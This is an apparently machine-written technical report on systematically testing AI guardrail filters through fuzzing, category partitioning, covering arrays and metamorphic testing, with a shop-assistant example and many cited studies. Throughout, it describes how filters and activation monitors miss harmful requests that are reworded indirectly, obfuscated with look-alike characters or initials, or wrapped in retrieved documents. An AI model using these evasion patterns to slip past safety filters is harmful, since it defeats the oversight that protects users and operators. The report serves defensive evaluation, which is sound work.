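# Testing AI guardrail filters systematically: fuzzing, differential testing and mutation testing

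## What guardrail filters do and what handwritten probes leave untested

A guardrail filter inspects text on its way into or out of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and either passes it or blocks it. An injection filter looks for text meant to give the model instructions its operator never authorised. A content filter looks for material that a written policy forbids, such as weapon-making advice or somebody else's private data. Companies add filters because training a model to refuse bad requests does not work reliably enough on its own.

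Developers usually test a filter with probes, which are inputs written by hand, each with an expected verdict. They might write forty messages the filter should block and forty it should allow, then release the filter if it gets them all right. But real users will send far more than eighty messages, and the probes weren't chosen at random. Engineers who work on parsers (programs that read structured text such as web pages) and sanitizers (programs that remove dangerous code from such text) have long had the same problem, and they built automatic methods for finding inputs that nobody had thought of. Much of that work also applies to guardrail filters.

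### Where filters sit and how they decide

Besides the user's message, a model may receive documents fetched from a company's files and results from tools, which are other programs such as an order database. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists filters for user input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls with their results, and model output. Input and output filters are the most common. Microsoft's Foundry platform can filter user input, tool calls, tool responses and output, but the owner must switch on the two tool filters. Microsoft's documentation describes an agent (a model that acts through tools) with a violence filter on only its input and output. That filter doesn't scan anything that passes between the agent and its tools, and probes typed into the chat box would never reveal this gap.

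The simplest filters are pattern rules, which compare the text with fixed expressions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers list words or phrases, such as profanity or competitors' names, for exact matching. Such a rule is fast and anyone can see why it fired, but it misses a word spelled slightly differently.

A small trained classifier learns from labelled examples and scores each new text. Llama Prompt Guard 2, an injection filter from Meta, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), far fewer than most language models have. Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks, so how it handles unknown ones has to be tested.

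A full language model can also act as judge. The developer writes instructions, appends the text to be checked and takes the verdict from the model's reply. This approach handles context better but is slower. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports that such judges are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers.

The remaining kind of filter reads the main model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. Because the model computes them anyway, a small classifier on top adds almost no computation. The field calls these classifiers activation probes, which are different from handwritten probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on them, which informed the ones now running on its Gemini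 models. The simplest version takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages over the whole text. A forbidden request that fills one line of a very long message barely moves that average, so newer designs use the highest-scoring tokens or short windows instead. *NeuroFilter* (2026) uses activations to protect private data in agents, and filters the input so that an attack stops before the agent starts computing a reply.

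Companies combine these kinds of filter. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the activation classifier gives each text a score *s*. The cascade passes the text if *s* ≤ τ₁, blocks it if *s* ≥ τ₂, and sends anything in between to a language model to judge. The language model received less than 10% of inputs, and the cascade still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system built at Anthropic that flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. A cascade has more than one boundary where testers can look for wrong verdicts.

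### A shop's support assistant

An online shop might have an assistant that answers questions about orders. A content filter enforces the shop's policy that customers may ask about their own orders but not anyone else's.

The filter first normalises each message by converting it to lower case, reducing repeated spaces to one, and replacing look-alike versions of a letter with a single standard code. Pattern rules then search the normalised text, for example for an order number that does not belong to the logged-in account. If no rule matches, a classifier scores the text from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a request for another customer's data, and the filter blocks the message if it scores 0.8 or above (an illustrative figure). Messages that pass go to the model, which can look up orders through a tool and may also refuse requests itself. The model receives the customer's original message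 rather than the normalised copy, so the filter and the model work from slightly different texts.

The filter's threshold is 0.8, meaning it blocks any input that scores 0.8 or higher. A miss (false negative) is an input that the filter should block but passes, and a false block (false positive) is one that it should pass but blocks. Suppose the shop labels 1,000 messages by hand and runs them through the filter (all counts here are illustrative).

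| Messages | Filter blocks | Filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that it should block | 38 | 12 (misses) |
| 950 that it should pass | 19 (false blocks) | 931 |

The filter classifies 969 of the 1,000 messages correctly but lets through 24% of the harmful ones. Its false-block rate is only 2% (19 of 950), but harmless messages are so common that they make up a third of everything it blocks. A single accuracy figure hides both error rates, which is why Kumar and colleagues define them separately, as the chance that a harmful text passes and the chance that a safe text is blocked.

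Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might cut the misses to 6 and raise the false blocks to 48. Developers often choose a threshold by running ordinary traffic through the filter and picking the score that blocks a tolerable share of it. For several of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues aimed to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The direction of the scale is also easy to get wrong. The settings table for Microsoft's filters labels "Low" as "least restrictive", but it is the strictest level because it flags everything from low severity upwards.

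In practice, the trade can be very lopsided. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that a filter blocks out of caution a "safety margin". Some weeks later, it rewrote the filter's rules, retrained the classifier on new data, and cut biology diversions by about 85%. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining changes the scores themselves, so it may reduce one type of error without increasing the other. It is harder to judge whether that happened here, because the 85% figure covers only diversions. On misses, Anthropic reports only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests.

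### Methods that go beyond a list

Fuzzing means automatically generating and running many inputs, often using earlier results to choose the next input. A fuzzing tool usually starts from existing inputs, called seeds, such as real customer messages, and changes them to produce variants.

Each variant then needs a correct verdict to compare with the filter's, and testers call the source of that verdict the oracle. A metamorphic relation makes the correct verdict easier to determine because it is a rule for how the verdict should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. For example, if a message asks for a stranger's order and the tool swaps in a different stranger's order number, the filter should still block the message. Differential testing gives the same input to two systems that should agree, and the tester examines the cases where they do not.

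Mutation testing checks whether a test suite can detect faults in the filter. An engineer makes a copy of the filter with one deliberate fault, such as a missing pattern rule, and runs the test suite to see whether any test fails. The faulty copy is called a mutant. People who write fuzzing tools often use "mutant" for a changed input as well, so this report calls a changed input message a variant and uses "mutant" only for a changed filter.

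### What people write when they write probes

Someone at the shop who writes bad requests to test the filter will probably start with a demand to see another customer's orders. The next few will repeat that demand with a name, an order number or a claim to be the manager. The list may never include a customer who mentions that she is collecting a parcel for her sister and asks which address it is going to. Her request is harder for the filter to catch because the policy forbids the answer but nothing in her wording sounds hostile.

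Some evidence suggests that filters do well on expected inputs and badly elsewhere. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the best-scoring of ten filters judged 91.0% of public benchmark prompts correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones, a sample of just 145. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), an injection classifier from the company Protect AI flagged all three explicit attack strings used as controls but none of 19 bundles of realistic files with attacks among them. This second contrast is weaker than it looks, because the test cut each bundle off at 512 tokens and the attacks may never have reached the classifier.

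Handwritten probes also tend to leave out the other text that accompanies a real request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) put retrieved documents around user requests and found that input filters changed their verdicts in 3 to 24% of cases, depending on the filter, with an average of 10.9%. Most of the changes were for the worse.

### The same request, asked bluntly and softly

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how probes mislead. Karne had a language model rate how openly each of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks states its aim. The model rated 335 as "blunt", 298 as "direct" and only 14 as "indirect". The rating instructions pushed short commands towards "blunt", so the split between blunt and direct is uncertain, but this does not affect the shortage of indirect requests. Benchmarks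 are longer and more careful than the lists most teams would write, but they too consist mostly of requests that state their aim openly.

The language model then wrote the two missing versions of each request and kept the original unchanged as the third. Two other models judged each set and accepted it only if both found the intent unchanged and their average score for explicitness, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose by at least two points from each level to the next.

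Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form, 71 in the direct form and 340 in the indirect form. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. A filter matters most for these requests, since blocking something the model would refuse anyway adds little.

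Four text guards, content filters that read only the words of the request, then scored all the versions. Each guard's threshold was set to block 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts and did not change across the three levels. The last column counts how many of the 344 had a wording that the guard passed and the model answered.

| Guard | Blocks, indirect | Blocks, direct | Blocks, blunt | Passes, of the 344 |
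|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of blunt harmful requests but only 15% when the same things were asked for indirectly, so a developer who tested it only with blunt probes would overestimate how much it catches. Classifiers that read activations had the same problem. The three that Karne reports in most detail let through between 259 and 270 of the 344 indirect requests. A stricter threshold does not reliably fix this. When the allowed rate of false blocks was raised tenfold, the number WildGuard let through fell to 39, but Llama Guard 3 still let through 272.

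Most of the indirect requests that got through seem to have been the original requests reworded. Some used a hypothetical or fictional frame, so they may have been milder, and the model and the guards may have been right to allow them. To check this, Karne graded the replies against the original request. Two automated graders agreed that at least one reply was harmful in 297 of the 344 cases, and two human annotators judged nearly all of a sample of 200 replies harmful. The annotators also checked 100 sets of rewrites, and one found the intent intact in 97% of them and the other in 100%.

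The annotations support the three-step scale less well. The annotators picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, where guessing would give 17%. The distinction between direct and blunt is therefore unreliable, although the indirect versions are clearly distinct from both. The versions also differed in length as well as wording, with medians of 46 tokens for indirect, 20 for direct and 32 for blunt. Length alone cannot explain the result, because the guards blocked more of the blunt versions than of the shorter direct ones.

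The exact counts also depend on the set-up. When Karne set the thresholds on a different collection of ordinary chats, the guards passed between 258 and 330 of the 344 requests. The threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard was so close to the top of its scale that 17 to 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, and its count of 153 is a majority vote over three runs. Repeating the experiment with another model, Qwen3-32B, gave 470 requests of the same type, and the guards passed between 195 and 422 of them. The 344 requests are hard by construction, so 321 of 344 is not Llama Guard 3's miss rate on harmful requests in general. Every request was a single message in English.

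None of the 647 was about a shop's order data, and a filter built for that one policy might depend on blunt wording either less or more. The shop can find out with little work by writing each of its existing probes at two or three levels of directness and setting the threshold on its own customers' harmless messages. It should also soften some harmless requests to check whether the filter has started blocking people for being polite.

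## Describing the range of inputs a filter should handle

Two requests for the same data can differ in more than directness. A customer may also write in Polish, upload a file, or put her request at the end of a long complaint about delivery. Before a tool can generate tests across this range, someone has to list which properties of an input matter and what values each can take. The standard procedure comes from Ostrand and Balcer's *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (1988). It was designed for ordinary programs but works for filters with some changes.

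### From a policy to factors and classes

The tester first picks a unit that can run on its own, in this case the filter without the model behind it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends running a suite of policy violations against the filter alone, then testing the filter and model together.

Next, the tester reads the written specification and marks every phrase that describes something affecting the program's behaviour. Each of these things becomes a factor, which the tester splits into classes whose members the program should treat alike. (Ostrand and Balcer call factors "categories" and classes "choices".) Knowledge of the program can suggest further classes. For example, if a sorting program allocates memory in blocks of 256, the tester might add arrays of under, exactly and over 256 items. A classifier's input limit calls for similar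 classes, because testing only messages within the limit would not show what happens to text beyond it.

Reading the policy this closely often exposes gaps. For example, the shop's policy leaves open whether the recipient of a gift may ask when it will arrive. Someone at the shop has to decide that before anyone can label a test. The shop might end up with this list (all classes and counts are illustrative).

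| Factor | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Policy category | Forbidden: another customer's address, order contents or payment details. Permitted: the customer's own order, a gift she ordered for someone else, a general question about privacy | 6 |
| Phrasing | Demand, direct question, indirect mention, quotation of someone else's words | 4 |
| Language | The eight languages the shop sells in | 8 |
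| Script or encoding | Usual script, transliteration into Latin letters, look-alike letters, misspelling, unusual spacing, machine encoding | 6 |
| Channel | Chat message, uploaded file, retrieved help page, result from the order tool | 4 |
| Position of the request | Start, middle or end of the text | 3 |
| Length | One sentence, one paragraph, just under the classifier's limit, over the limit | 4 |

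Half of the policy categories are permitted, and they are designed to resemble the forbidden ones. For example, a customer who ordered a present for her sister is allowed to ask which address it is going to. If the sister placed the order, the policy forbids answering, although the two messages could be worded almost identically. Without such pairs, a filter that blocked every message mentioning an address and a relative would get a perfect score.

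Multiplying the numbers gives 6 × 4 × 8 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 55,296 combinations, some of which make no sense. Ostrand and Balcer had the same problem with a simple text-search command. Their factors gave 1,944 combinations, including an empty search pattern that contained several blanks. They cut these to 678 with rules that excluded contradictions. They then marked four classes that cause an error regardless of the other choices, such as a missing file, and tested each only once, which left 125 tests. Marking three more classes for a single test each reduced the total to 40.

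That last step requires judgement, and a wrong judgement could hide faults. One team applied the whole method to a program of about 35,000 statements. The team's 1,022 tests led to 39 bug fixes, but an independent group then found another 19 faults in the code. There is more reason for caution with a filter, because a misspelling might fool it only in Polish, whereas a missing file always produces the same error.

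The shop needs only two rules to exclude contradictory combinations. Transliteration into Latin letters applies only to languages written in another script, say three of the eight, and a one-sentence request needs only one position. These rules leave 41,280 combinations.

### Testing every pair or triple

The shop cannot write and label 41,280 kinds of message, but it can test every pair of classes with far fewer messages. A covering array is a table of tests in which every possible combination of classes from any *t* factors appears in at least one row. With *t* = 2, at least one row combines Polish with misspelling, at least one combines Polish with an uploaded file, and so on. Each row sets all seven factors, so it covers 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs.

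The two largest factors set the minimum number of tests needed to cover all pairs. Eight languages and six policy categories make 48 pairs, and each test can cover only one of them, so the minimum is 48. For triples, the three largest factors set the minimum at 8 × 6 × 6 = 288. The shop's rules remove five pairs of language and script, which lowers the minimum for triples to 258 but doesn't change the minimum for pairs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists ACTS and PICT among the tools that build covering arrays. Their arrays may be longer than the minimum. For 20 factors with ten classes each, the minimum for pairs is 100 tests, and one tool produced an array of 180.

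That example comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which also examines how many conditions must coincide before software fails. It compares 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Based on this kind of evidence, *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors. The shop would need at least 1,032 tests to cover all combinations of four.

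Pairwise testing can miss many bugs even in ordinary software. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, it caught over 80% of some types of flaw but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interface. The evidence also covers only failures that somebody could diagnose. The medical study left out 233 of its 342 recalls because the records gave too little detail.

### Why a classifier may need more than pairs

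Failures in ordinary code probably involve few conditions because programmers write few conditions into each decision. If a fault is in code that runs only after a check such as "if the order is a gift and the address is abroad", a test that meets both conditions will reach it. A trained classifier instead adds up many small influences, and every factor can raise or lower its score.

Suppose a filter blocks any request that scores 0.8 or above, and a blunt English request for a stranger's address scores 0.95. Suppose also that making the request indirect, translating it, misspelling it and burying it in a long text each lower the score by 0.04. Any three of these changes leave the score at 0.83, so the filter still blocks the request, but all four lower it to 0.79, and the filter misses it. A pairwise array may include a row that combines all four changes and so catch the miss, but this is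 no longer guaranteed.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured how much such arrays miss on models that answer questions about images. They damaged 1,500 image-question pairs with five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change, each at four strengths, and tested all 400 combinations of an image change with a text change. Two Qwen models each answered several hundred questions correctly under every change applied alone. The models got 26 to 29% of those questions wrong under at least one combination, even though they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests.

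An array that covers every pair of classes from different factors needs at least 25 rows, because two of the factors have five classes each. Arrays of that size found 53 to 57% of the affected questions. Random selection found about 43%, and running the strongest changes first found 65 to 68%. Ordering the combinations by how often other models had failed on them found about 80%, and ordering them by the same model's failures on other images did about as well. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, so chance explains few of them.

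These models were answering questions rather than filtering text, so the percentages may not apply to filters. But the failures clustered at particular settings of all four factors, a pattern Kuhn and colleagues seldom saw in ordinary software. So the shop should treat an array of pairs as a minimum and add rows near the combinations where earlier versions of its filter, or other filters, have failed.

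### Many wordings for each class

Category partitioning also assumes that any member of a class will expose a fault as well as any other. Tests of hate speech classifiers show that this assumption can fail badly. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines 29 narrow classes of message, 18 hateful and 11 permitted, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people who deal with online hate professionally. Each permitted message differs as little as possible from a hateful one, for instance by negating it or quoting it to object to it. Templates with a blank for the target group produced the same sentence about seven groups. Five annotators checked every message, and 3,728 remained after the team removed unclear ones.

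Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly classified 98.6% of openly hateful messages but only 3.8% of messages that negated a hateful statement and 15.6% of those that quoted hate to denounce it. SiftNinja, a rival service, passed almost everything, so it got 96.2% of the negated messages right but only 7.9% of the openly hateful ones. A test suite with only forbidden or only permitted messages would have made one of these services look excellent. A classifier built on the language model BERT got about one in nine openly hateful messages wrong, so a test with a single such message could easily have missed the problem.

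A later version, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), covers ten languages with 36,582 messages, a count given in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Its developers dropped two classes that had no direct equivalent in most of the languages and reworked the spelling changes for Arabic and Mandarin. The shop would also need people who know each language, since translating its English tests word for word could produce messages that no customer would write.

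Newer classifiers still have some of the old weaknesses. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 misjudged 94% of the messages that quoted hate to condemn it. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models as classifiers, and all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on permitted messages) above 0.95. Yet one model, Hy4 Preview, changed its verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates when only the target group changed. It missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate this difference.

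Wang and Song also found that some apparent bias came from the test suite. The models seemed to block harmless messages about certain groups too often, but most of that difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates. The suite includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. The shop can avoid the same mistake by keeping a sentence the same except for whose order it concerns, such as a sister's, a neighbour's or an employee's. The number of wordings each combination needs depends on the error rate the shop is willing to accept.

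### Scores from other domains

The shop might hope to avoid this work by buying a filter with a good published score. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters in eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. They used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 official policies. For each rule, other models wrote messages that broke it and harmless messages on the same topic.

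The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of forbidden messages that the filter blocks) and precision (the share of blocked messages that are forbidden).

| Filter | Finance | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.4 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 | 67.9 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
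| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's OmniMod API | 16.6 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 10.1 |

Llama Guard 4 performs about as well as Granite Guardian on cybersecurity, but on rules from the EU AI Act, Llama Guard 4 catches almost nothing. Scores also vary within a domain. Under Instagram's policies, the 19 filters averaged 71.5 on hate speech and 27.3 on people misrepresenting their identity. Rankings vary less than scores. The same half-dozen filters come near the top in most domains, so it is reasonable to avoid a filter that does poorly in all of them.

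Some filters may score low only because their developers had a different policy in mind, but they will still miss what the buyer's own policy forbids. None of the eight domains is online retail, so the shop can infer little about how filters handle requests for order data, even from Granite Guardian's score of 90.4 in finance.

### Coverage inside the model

Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of code lines that their tests execute, and many fuzzing tools use this figure to choose their next input. It is useful for the shop's normaliser and pattern rules, where an unexecuted line may be a rule that no test has triggered. It is of little use for the classifier, which performs essentially the same multiplications and additions on every message, so even a customer typing "hello" would run nearly all of its code. The classifier's learning is stored in its parameters, and it uses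 all of them whether its verdict is right or wrong.

Researchers have tried judging test suites by counting the neurons (individual units of a network) that at least one test activates strongly. Wan and Wang cite earlier work in which raising this count did not reliably find more defects. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose measures that focus on the activations most relevant to safety. They designed these measures to judge test suites for a model's own refusals, but testers could apply the same calculation to any filter whose activations they can read.

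They first give the model 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, and record its activations in the middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. For a new prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*), the score on direction *v*ⱼ is

*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼᵀ(*h*(*x*) − μ₀),

where μ₀ is the average over the calibration set. The simplest of the six measures is the share of directions on which at least one test scores above a fixed level. Another counts the directions that are among the two strongest for some test, and a third counts how many of ten bands of intensity the tests reach on each direction. The other three concern combinations. One is the share of pairs of directions that some test activates together. For the last two, the calibration prompts are grouped into 32 clusters, and the measures are the share of clusters that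 the tests reach and the share with a test far from the cluster's centre.

Wei and colleagues tested these measures on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each and two collections of harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts to a test suite raised the average neuron measure by 22% on one collection and 43% on the other, but raised the RACC average by only 0.8% and 2.7%. Suites that spanned ten types of harm scored 52% higher on RACC than suites of the same size that spanned two, while the neuron measures barely changed. RACC seems to reflect the variety of harmful topics in a suite.

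It is less clear whether RACC registers faults, which here are prompts that got a model to comply with a harmful request. Adding these prompts raised the RACC average by 7.7% and 17.9% on the two collections, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the same number of ordinary harmful prompts. On Vicuna, one of the three models, the two kinds of prompt had almost the same effect on the first collection. In a separate check of the settings with that model and collection, the successful prompts raised five of the six measures by less than the ordinary ones. A test suite could therefore gain coverage without getting better at finding failures.

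A further problem for testing filters is that RACC deliberately gives harmless prompts no credit. A suite could score well without including any permitted prompts that resemble harmful ones, and therefore without testing for false blocks. The measures also do not separate harm from topic very cleanly. The prompt that most increased the coverage of pairs was an innocent question about protecting user data from hackers. The calibration set also limits what the measures can detect, since a type of harm missing from it may have no direction of its own.

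### A coverage table for the shop

A count of tested combinations is a cruder measure than RACC, but anyone with the test files can check the count. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* uses the untested combinations as a rough guide to the remaining risk, because nobody has shown that the program works on them.

Suppose the shop has 220 rows with five wordings each, 1,100 messages in all, and stores the seven classes with each message. A reviewer can then recount each line of the table below (test counts are illustrative). The figures for pairs and triples exclude contradictory combinations.

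| What the shop counts | Possible | Tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classes | 35 | 35 | Nothing |
| Pairs of classes | 509 | 503 | Order-tool results in six languages, because the test database has only English and German text |
| Triples of classes | 3,995 | 3,350 | 645 triples, including all that contain a missing pair |
| Policy category with phrasing and language | 192 | 192 | Nothing |
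| Forbidden messages with a permitted look-alike | 550 | 510 | 40 encoded messages that nobody has rewritten |
| Pattern rules that some test triggers | 12 | 11 | The rule for an old format of order number |

The table counts what the shop tried, so the filter's verdicts need a separate record. It also doesn't show factors the shop left out. For example, the list has no entry for conversations, so a customer who spread a forbidden request over three messages would not appear in it. Kang and colleagues found that most filters scored higher on conversations than on single messages in the two domains they compared, so a reviewer has good reason to ask for that factor.

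## Deciding the right verdict for a generated input

A fuzzing tool could turn the shop's 1,100 test messages into 100,000 variants overnight, too many for anyone to read. Someone testing a parser at that scale can look for crashes, because a crash is a fault whatever the input was. But a filter that wrongly passes a message returns "pass", exactly as it does for a harmless one, so the tester can't spot the mistake without knowing the right verdict. Software testers call the difficulty of determining the correct output for a given input the oracle problem.

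### Where a verdict can come from

The written policy is the final authority on the right verdict. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a developer's documented safety claims to determine what counts as a test and whether the model should refuse. The shop's rule about other customers' orders can be used the same way, but a person or program still has to apply it to each variant.

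Having a person check each message against the policy is the most reliable method, but by far the slowest. If each message took 20 seconds, to pick an illustrative figure, one reader would need about 556 hours for 100,000 variants, and unclear cases need a second reader. A language model acting as judge is much faster, but it may miss the same things the filter misses. Letting each variant inherit its seed's label takes the least work. If the seed was forbidden and the tool only misspelled a word, the variant is probably forbidden too.

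Planted markers remove the need to interpret replies. The shop could add a fictional customer to its test database, with an address that appears nowhere else, and have a program search the assistant's replies for that address. Two recent benchmarks for injected instructions work in a similar way. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls and sent emails with true-or-false tests, and uses a judge model only to assess a single extracted piece of text. *MetaPI* (2026) excludes runs in which the planted text never reached the agent, and cases where the agent meets the success criterion even without it. The shop should likewise confirm that the order tool returned the fictional record and that the address doesn't appear in replies to innocent questions.

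A marker tests the whole assistant, though. If the input filter fails to block a forbidden request but the model refuses it, the address never appears and the program reports no leak. Markers work better for testing an output filter, which should block any reply that gives the fictional customer's address to anyone else.

### Relations between verdicts

Metamorphic relations can expose an error even when nobody knows the right verdict for either message. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define one as an implication:

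*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

In words, if the inputs are related by *R*ᵢ, the outputs must be related by *R*ₒ. For the shop, let *x* be a message together with the account that sent it, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the filter blocks the message and 0 if it lets the message through. Let *t* be a change to the input. If *t* preserves everything relevant to the policy, then *f*(*t*(*x*)) should equal *f*(*x*). If *t* turns a forbidden request into a permitted one, or vice versa, then *f*(*t*(*x*)) should equal 1 − *f*(*x*).

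| Seed | Change | Expected effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for the address on a stranger's order | A different stranger's order number | None, still block |
| The same | Translation into Polish | None, still block |
| The same | A long complaint about delivery in front | None, still block |
| A customer who ordered her sister a gift asks where it is going | The sister placed the order instead | Reversal, from pass to block |
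| A customer asks for the address on a stranger's order | The order's owner sends the same message | Reversal, from block to pass |

A filter that blocks everything satisfies the first three relations, so a test suite also needs relations that reverse the verdict. The gift example swaps two people with different roles, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) uses the same kind of swap to illustrate a change that should flip the answer. The last row leaves the message unchanged, so a classifier that reads only the text must give both versions the same score. The shop can enforce this part of its policy only with a rule that looks up whose order it is.

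A violation shows that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, but not which. A relation can also hold when both verdicts are wrong. To measure how often this happens, Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of the relations, and ran about 561,000 tests on three language models doing tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average. In about 27% of tests, the relation held although the model had answered the seed wrongly. In another 11%, the model answered the seed correctly but violated the relation, so checking only the seed's answer against its label would have missed the violation.

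The models did worst on the relation that swaps two entities with different roles, violating it 80% of the time. Some of those violations may be false alarms, because the task often has several correct answers and the comparison program could mistake two different correct answers for a contradiction. A filter returns only block or pass, so its verdicts are easy to compare.

### Relations taken from real messages

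*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) bases its relations on how people already avoid moderation. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from English and Chinese sources, including Twitter posts, spam texts and comments on a shopping site. They judged that 1,476 were toxic and that 121 of those had been deliberately altered to get past a filter. The alterations fell into eleven kinds, such as look-alike characters, sound-alike words, and harmless text around the message. Each kind became an equality relation, on the reasoning that an altered toxic message is still toxic.

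The team then tested three commercial moderation services and two research models. It kept only seeds that the system under test already blocked, so any variant that passed did so because of the change. The error-finding rate is the share of variants that passed. For the worst combinations of change and topic, the highest reported rates were 83.9% for Google's Perspective, 82.5% for Huawei and 51% for Baidu, although the detailed results list 52.2% for Baidu. Baidu and Huawei blocked every variant with spaces inserted into words, probably because they clean up the text first. For one of the eleven relations, no variant passed any of the systems.

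Wang and colleagues also retrained their own abuse classifier on 300 variants that had fooled it. Error-finding rates fell from 12–81.4% to 0–5.9%, while accuracy on the original test set fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. The retest used the same eleven relations, so it does not measure how well the classifier would handle variants generated with other relations.

Two annotators rated whether 1,100 of the variants were still toxic, 100 for each kind of change, and the average score was 4.51 out of 5. That is reassuring overall, but the average could hide a low score for one of the eleven kinds. The 83.9% came from replacing words with their initials, and a reader might not recognise an insult after that change.

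The same research group later applied the method to images and sound. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined 5,000 social media images, found 240 that were toxic and deliberately altered, and derived 21 relations from them, such as blurring the text or scribbling over it. Error-finding rates reached 100% on commercial services, and retraining a research model cut its error-finding rate from 100% to 6%.

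*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,000 clips, of which 1,603 passed the annotators' checks. The team derived 14 relations, including changes of pitch, added echo and broken-up speech. The highest error-finding rates on five commercial services were 16.7% for Nextdata, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% for Baidu, 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent. Retraining cut a research model's rate from as much as 45.7% to nearly zero. The team defined an ideal relation as one where people give both clips the same label but the software doesn't. Choosing changes this way partly explains the high rates, which measure resistance to evasion rather than errors on ordinary traffic.

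### Counting flips

Testers can also measure how often a change alters the verdict without labelling anything. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* calls this the flip rate. For *N* requests, where *x*′ is request *x* with retrieved documents added, it is

flip rate = (number of requests with *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*′)) / *N*.

The 10.9% average reported earlier for input filters came from five filters and 6,795 harmful requests, each combined with five harmless Wikipedia passages. When the same filters checked models' replies, their verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases.

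Judging whether a flip made a verdict worse requires labels. Every request in that experiment was harmful, so the researchers could tell that 72% of the input flips went from right to wrong. For replies, they labelled 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. On 1,569 harmless requests, the input filters flipped about 14% of the time, but only 33% of those flips went from right to wrong. The documents seem to push verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the request is harmful, which removes some false blocks and adds some misses.

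Even a single document changed many verdicts, and adding more made little difference. Instructing the filters to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate for three of the five input filters. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one, so a lower flip rate isn't always an improvement.

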